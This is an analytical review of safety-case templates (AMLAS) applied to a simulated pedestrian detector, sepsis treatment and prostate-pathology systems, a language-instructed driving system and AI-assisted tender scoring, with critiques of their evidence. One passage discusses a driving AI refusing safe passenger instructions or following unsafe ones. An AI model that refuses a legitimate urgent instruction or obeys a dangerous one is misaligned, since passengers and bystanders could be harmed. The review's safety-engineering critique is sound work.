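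The simulator's catalogue supplied eight human figures, and the team recorded each in 616 scenarios. It also recorded five plain shapes, such as cones and cylinders, for which the car should not brake. It then divided the human figures among the three data sets so that none appears in more than one. This division is a good defence against leakage, but it means that the 202,712 verification images of pedestrians show only three people: a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. The images are good evidence about how the detector handles distance and angle, but weak evidence about how it would handle a fourth person's clothes.

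The claim that the data are complete has a similar weakness. The data had to include every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions. The team took its list of types from the simulator's catalogue, but a team working on real roads would have no such list.

### The test results

Most of SMIRK's requirements came from earlier work. The team took the four-second limit from a similar system and checked it against the car's braking distances. It took a 93% accuracy requirement from an example in the AMLAS manual. A component could meet that requirement by never reporting anyone, but SMIRK's separate limit on misses rules this out. The team justified the 93% by showing that SMIRK could achieve it, which doesn't show that 93% is safe enough. A formal review by the partner organisations was more productive and added two requirements, that SMIRK must recognise pedestrians of any size and that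 it must recognise them whatever their appearance.

The table shows the main results on the verification images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False reports per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

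The first row understates SMIRK's performance. Borg and colleagues divided by all the images, including 5,880 that contain no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored 96.3%. Counting only images that contain a pedestrian, the detection rate was 99.9% for the detector alone and 98.0% with the guard. SMIRK also located every pedestrian to within 13 centimetres, inside its limit of 50.

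Engineers from a firm that had not developed the model ran these tests and concluded that it met all the requirements, but the last row shows otherwise. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the testers applied a limit of 3%. SMIRK with the guard meets the 3% limit but not the written one. Removing the guard brings it within the written limit but leads to too many false reports, so neither version meets every requirement as written. The 3% may be a deliberate change that never reached the requirements document, or a mistake. The links in AMLAS between requirements and test results make such a mismatch easy to find, but someone still has to compare the two.

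Within 80 metres, the guard removed 307 false reports but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, about nine for every false report removed. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them were in images of the road worker. The development data contained two men and a woman in business or casual clothes, so the guard probably treated the worker as an unfamiliar object.

Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group, because the detector misses about a quarter of the images of a child more than 80 metres away. Within 80 metres, though, the complete system missed 294 images of the child and more than 2,500 of the road worker. These counts could understate the consequences, because SMIRK never reconsiders an object it has rejected, so one wrong decision by the guard could stop the car from braking for that worker at all.

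### Braking in the simulator

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. It selected them from 2,430 combinations, aiming to include every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, at least once. SMIRK started braking in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a plain shape in 13 further scenarios. The team repeated the scenarios with their numerical values varied by up to 10%, and reports that these tests also succeeded.

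Four of the 25 encounters involved the road worker, so there were eight such tests, counting the varied copies. If the guard made the car ignore the worker on one approach in 20, there would still be a 66% chance that all eight tests would succeed. The system tests therefore give little reassurance about the problem in the image results.

The two collisions count as passes because the requirement is to start braking. In one, the pedestrian was 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. The second result is strange, because the car and pedestrian would have met after about a second, and a car braking as hard as the first one did would have lost roughly 4 metres per second by then. The car seems to have braked late. The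 test measured delay only from the moment the radar reported the danger, so it would not detect a late radar report.

### What the SMIRK team found difficult

The hardest evidence to produce was about objects that are not pedestrians. A camera on a real road records dogs, bins, bushes and shadows without anyone planning to include them, but the simulator shows only what developers add. The team set the detector's confidence threshold so that it made false reports in about 0.1% of development images, where the only non-pedestrian object was a cylinder. The rate rose to 0.42% on the internal test data, which introduced cones and spheres. Borg and colleagues say it is still an open question how to specify such counterexamples for simulated data.

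The guard also took several attempts. At first the team gave it the whole camera image, but a small object changed the total error too little for the guard to detect. Giving it the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape, worked better. The guard still could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a pedestrian at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

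The project team also struggled to agree on what the results meant. If the detector finds a pedestrian but draws the box badly, the usual scoring method counts a false positive, although braking would be correct. The team had to reserve the term "ghost braking" for errors by the whole car, and recommends that other projects train their staff in these definitions.

Another difficulty was that the industrial partners were very reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, so the project removed most records of which partner had done what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their study. Missing records would weaken a real safety case more, because claims about competent staff and independent testing depend on knowing who did the work.

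They have little criticism of AMLAS itself. They found it compatible with ISO 21448 and were able to apply both after building a first prototype. Their main reservation is that both give only high-level guidance. Each team has to work out the details, which is where the problems with the 3% limit and the road worker arose.

### Wildfires, sepsis and prostate cancer

Richard Hawkins, who led the writing of the AMLAS manual, also led a complete AMLAS safety case for a system that detects wildfires from satellite images and sends alerts. According to Paterson and colleagues' summary, the argument focuses on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, and explains how each stage of development controls them. The safety case shows that AMLAS can be used outside road vehicles, although one of the method's inventors was in charge.

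Doctors treating sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail, face a harder problem because they often disagree about the right treatment. The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. The original version received a reward if the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care and a penalty if not.

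Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied parts of AMLAS to this system. With no agreed treatment to use as a specification, they asked clinical experts to help define decisions that are dangerous in almost any case:

- giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure
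- giving no fluid to a patient who has low blood pressure and probably too little fluid in the circulation
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who already has too much

They then retrained the model with an extra penalty for each of these decisions. At 984,269 recorded decision points, the doctors had made one of the four decisions 21,489 times. The original model recommended one 20,079 times, and the retrained model did so 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the doctors.

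This is a modest improvement in the property the team measured. The retrained model still recommended thousands of actions that its developers define as unsafe, because a penalty discourages an action without forbidding it. The definitions are simple thresholds for blood pressure, fluid and dose, so a conventional guard could catch every such recommendation and refer it to a doctor. The guard should not block them outright, because some patients need unusual treatment. Festor and colleagues mention patients with bleeding around the brain, whose blood pressure doctors may deliberately keep high.

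The figures also come from the records used to train the model, and they don't show whether patients would do better. When the model recommends a dose that the doctor didn't give, nobody knows what would have happened. Festor and colleagues did not try to estimate those outcomes and left the data and deployment stages of AMLAS out of the project.

A system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer from tissue samples was already in clinical use when staff noticed a hazard that the design-stage analysis had missed. Paterson and colleagues describe it as a "true positive classification but under-annotated tissue map", meaning that the system correctly reported cancer but did not mark all of the affected tissue. The case would pass a test that scored only the diagnosis, but a doctor who relied on the map might underestimate the extent of the disease.

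After the discovery, the team went back to the hazard analysis in the first stage of AMLAS, which is how the method is meant to work. The discovery also shows that a hazard analysis can follow the template and still be incomplete. Staff are more likely to notice such problems if the system is introduced into practice carefully. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes a phased introduction at three sites in the National Health Service. In the early phases, pathologists completed and locked their own report before they looked at the AI's output, and then recorded certain disagreements. However, the protocol compared diagnoses and cancer grades, so pathologists might still not record an incomplete map if the diagnosis and grade were correct.

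Doctors use the output of both medical systems and may trust it too much or too little. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that approaches such as AMLAS help make the AI function trustworthy but do not fully address how clinicians use it.

### Reinforcement learning and spoken instructions

AMLAS was written mainly for labelled examples, and the AI Clinician shows where it has to change for reinforcement learning. The data template contains a claim that the labels are accurate, but a treatment record has no label for the correct dose. The reward contains much of the specification, so the safety case needs a claim that the reward reflects the hazards. Festor and colleagues set their penalty at 30 points by trial and error. A reviewer would want to know why 30 is enough, and whether the penalty made the model worse in other situations.

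Verification also changes, because a treatment policy has to be judged by what happens to the patient over time, whereas a stop-sign detector's answer can be compared with a label. Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 0, the original model's at 99.5 and the retrained model's at 90. These estimates depend on the reward function, so they cannot show that it was the right one. Paterson and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the areas to which AMLAS still has to be adapted. Other researchers have written a safety case for the reinforcement-learning part of an autonomous vehicle made by Quanser.

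Some newer driving systems accept instructions in ordinary language. One of them, SimLingo, takes camera images and a passenger's words, and produces driving actions and a commentary. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (VLA stands for "vision, language and action"), Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) argue that existing templates don't cover the new hazard that the car may follow an unsafe instruction. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse when a child is behind it.

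Yu and colleagues add two templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Both are necessary, because a car that ignored every instruction would satisfy the first. Each template divides its claim by situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing, because an instruction that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in another. Ordinary hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so they extend it with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

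One reason given for the second template is that a car that refuses safe instructions would lose points in the simulator's driving test. Safety is a better reason, because refusing could be fatal if a passenger shouts "stop" after seeing a cyclist the camera has missed. The analysis of safe events does not include a risk rating, so it could fail to show how serious such a refusal would be.

Yu and colleagues also provide a procedure for building the safety case. In its last steps, the team finds a suitable item in the system's documents for each of the lowest-level claims and attaches it as evidence. The procedure has no step for a claim that no document supports or that a document contradicts. Yu and colleagues expect the analysis to expose missing safety requirements, but a team that followed the steps literally would look only for supporting evidence, which is the bias Leveson warned about.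 The published case for SimLingo is partial and has no test results, so it shows how one might organise the argument but not whether SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work.

### Judging tenders without a right answer

The CSIRO library has been tried on scoring bids for government contracts, a task with no correct answers. Two people normally score each bid independently, but in a pilot system GPT-4o replaced one of them. Lee and colleagues could not measure its accuracy, because the only reference is other people's judgement. They therefore claimed that a person and the AI together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people.

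Lee and colleagues used 200 synthetic tenders to test whether an AI could safely replace one of two human reviewers. The two humans were inconsistent with each other in 3.0% of cases on average, and the human and the AI in 2.8%. Both figures were below the 5% limit Lee and colleagues had set, and they conclude that the AI can safely replace one reviewer.

The numbers do not support such a firm conclusion. The 5% limit was supposed to apply to the difference between the two arrangements, but Lee and colleagues compared it with the 2.8% itself. A 5% limit on the difference would have allowed inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%. They state that the result is below 5% with 95% confidence but give no confidence interval. If each tender counts as one trial, even five inconsistent tenders out of 200 would be slightly too many to support that statement. Several scores per tender would provide more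 data, though scores for the same tender are unlikely to be independent.

Agreement between the human reviewer and the AI is also a poor measure of fairness. If both tend to favour large, well-known companies, they will agree more often and the measured inconsistency will fall. A better test would include pairs of bids that differ only in the company's name or size, so that a change in score would reveal the bias. Lee and colleagues did measure deviations in fairness, but the published argument relies on the inconsistency figures.

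### How strong is the evidence for templates?

| Trial | Who carried it out | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | A team independent of AMLAS, after a workshop with its authors | All six AMLAS stages, in a simulator |
| Wildfire alerts | A team led by the lead author of the AMLAS manual | A complete AMLAS argument |
| AI Clinician | A team that included two AMLAS authors | Some AMLAS stages, on past patient records |
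| Prostate cancer | A team that included two AMLAS authors | Clinical use |
| SimLingo | The authors of the templates | A partial argument |
| Tender evaluation | The authors of the templates | One comparison, on synthetic tenders |

These trials show that engineers can fill in the templates for very different systems, but they are much weaker evidence that the result is safer. Five of the six involved people who had developed the method and knew how to fill gaps that a newcomer would struggle with. Paterson and colleagues say that their further case studies will provide "qualitative insights" into whether AMLAS is feasible and produces a clear safety case, but neither would show that it finds more dangerous faults.

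Some of the trials led to changes. The SMIRK review added requirements, the sepsis analysis led to a retrained model, and the prostate team revised its hazard analysis. But none of the six trials compared teams that used a template with teams that didn't, and competent engineers might have made the same changes with an ordinary hazard analysis and a good test plan. SMIRK also shows why a template shouldn't be judged by whether a team completes it. Its team produced every item on the list and used independent testers, but still reported that a requirement had been met even though the published numbers exceed the written limit.

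In a fair comparison, researchers would give several teams the same component, with known faults hidden in its data, requirements and test reports. Half the teams would use a template, and the researchers would count how many faults each team caught before approving the system. If teams with a template caught 60% of the faults and the others caught 40%, the study would need about 94 chances to catch a fault in each group to detect the difference reliably, for example ten teams per group with ten faults each. It would need more if a team that misses one fault tends to miss the others. SMIRK would be a practical component to start with because its code, images and safety case are already public, and the mismatch between 1% and 3% could serve as one of the faults.
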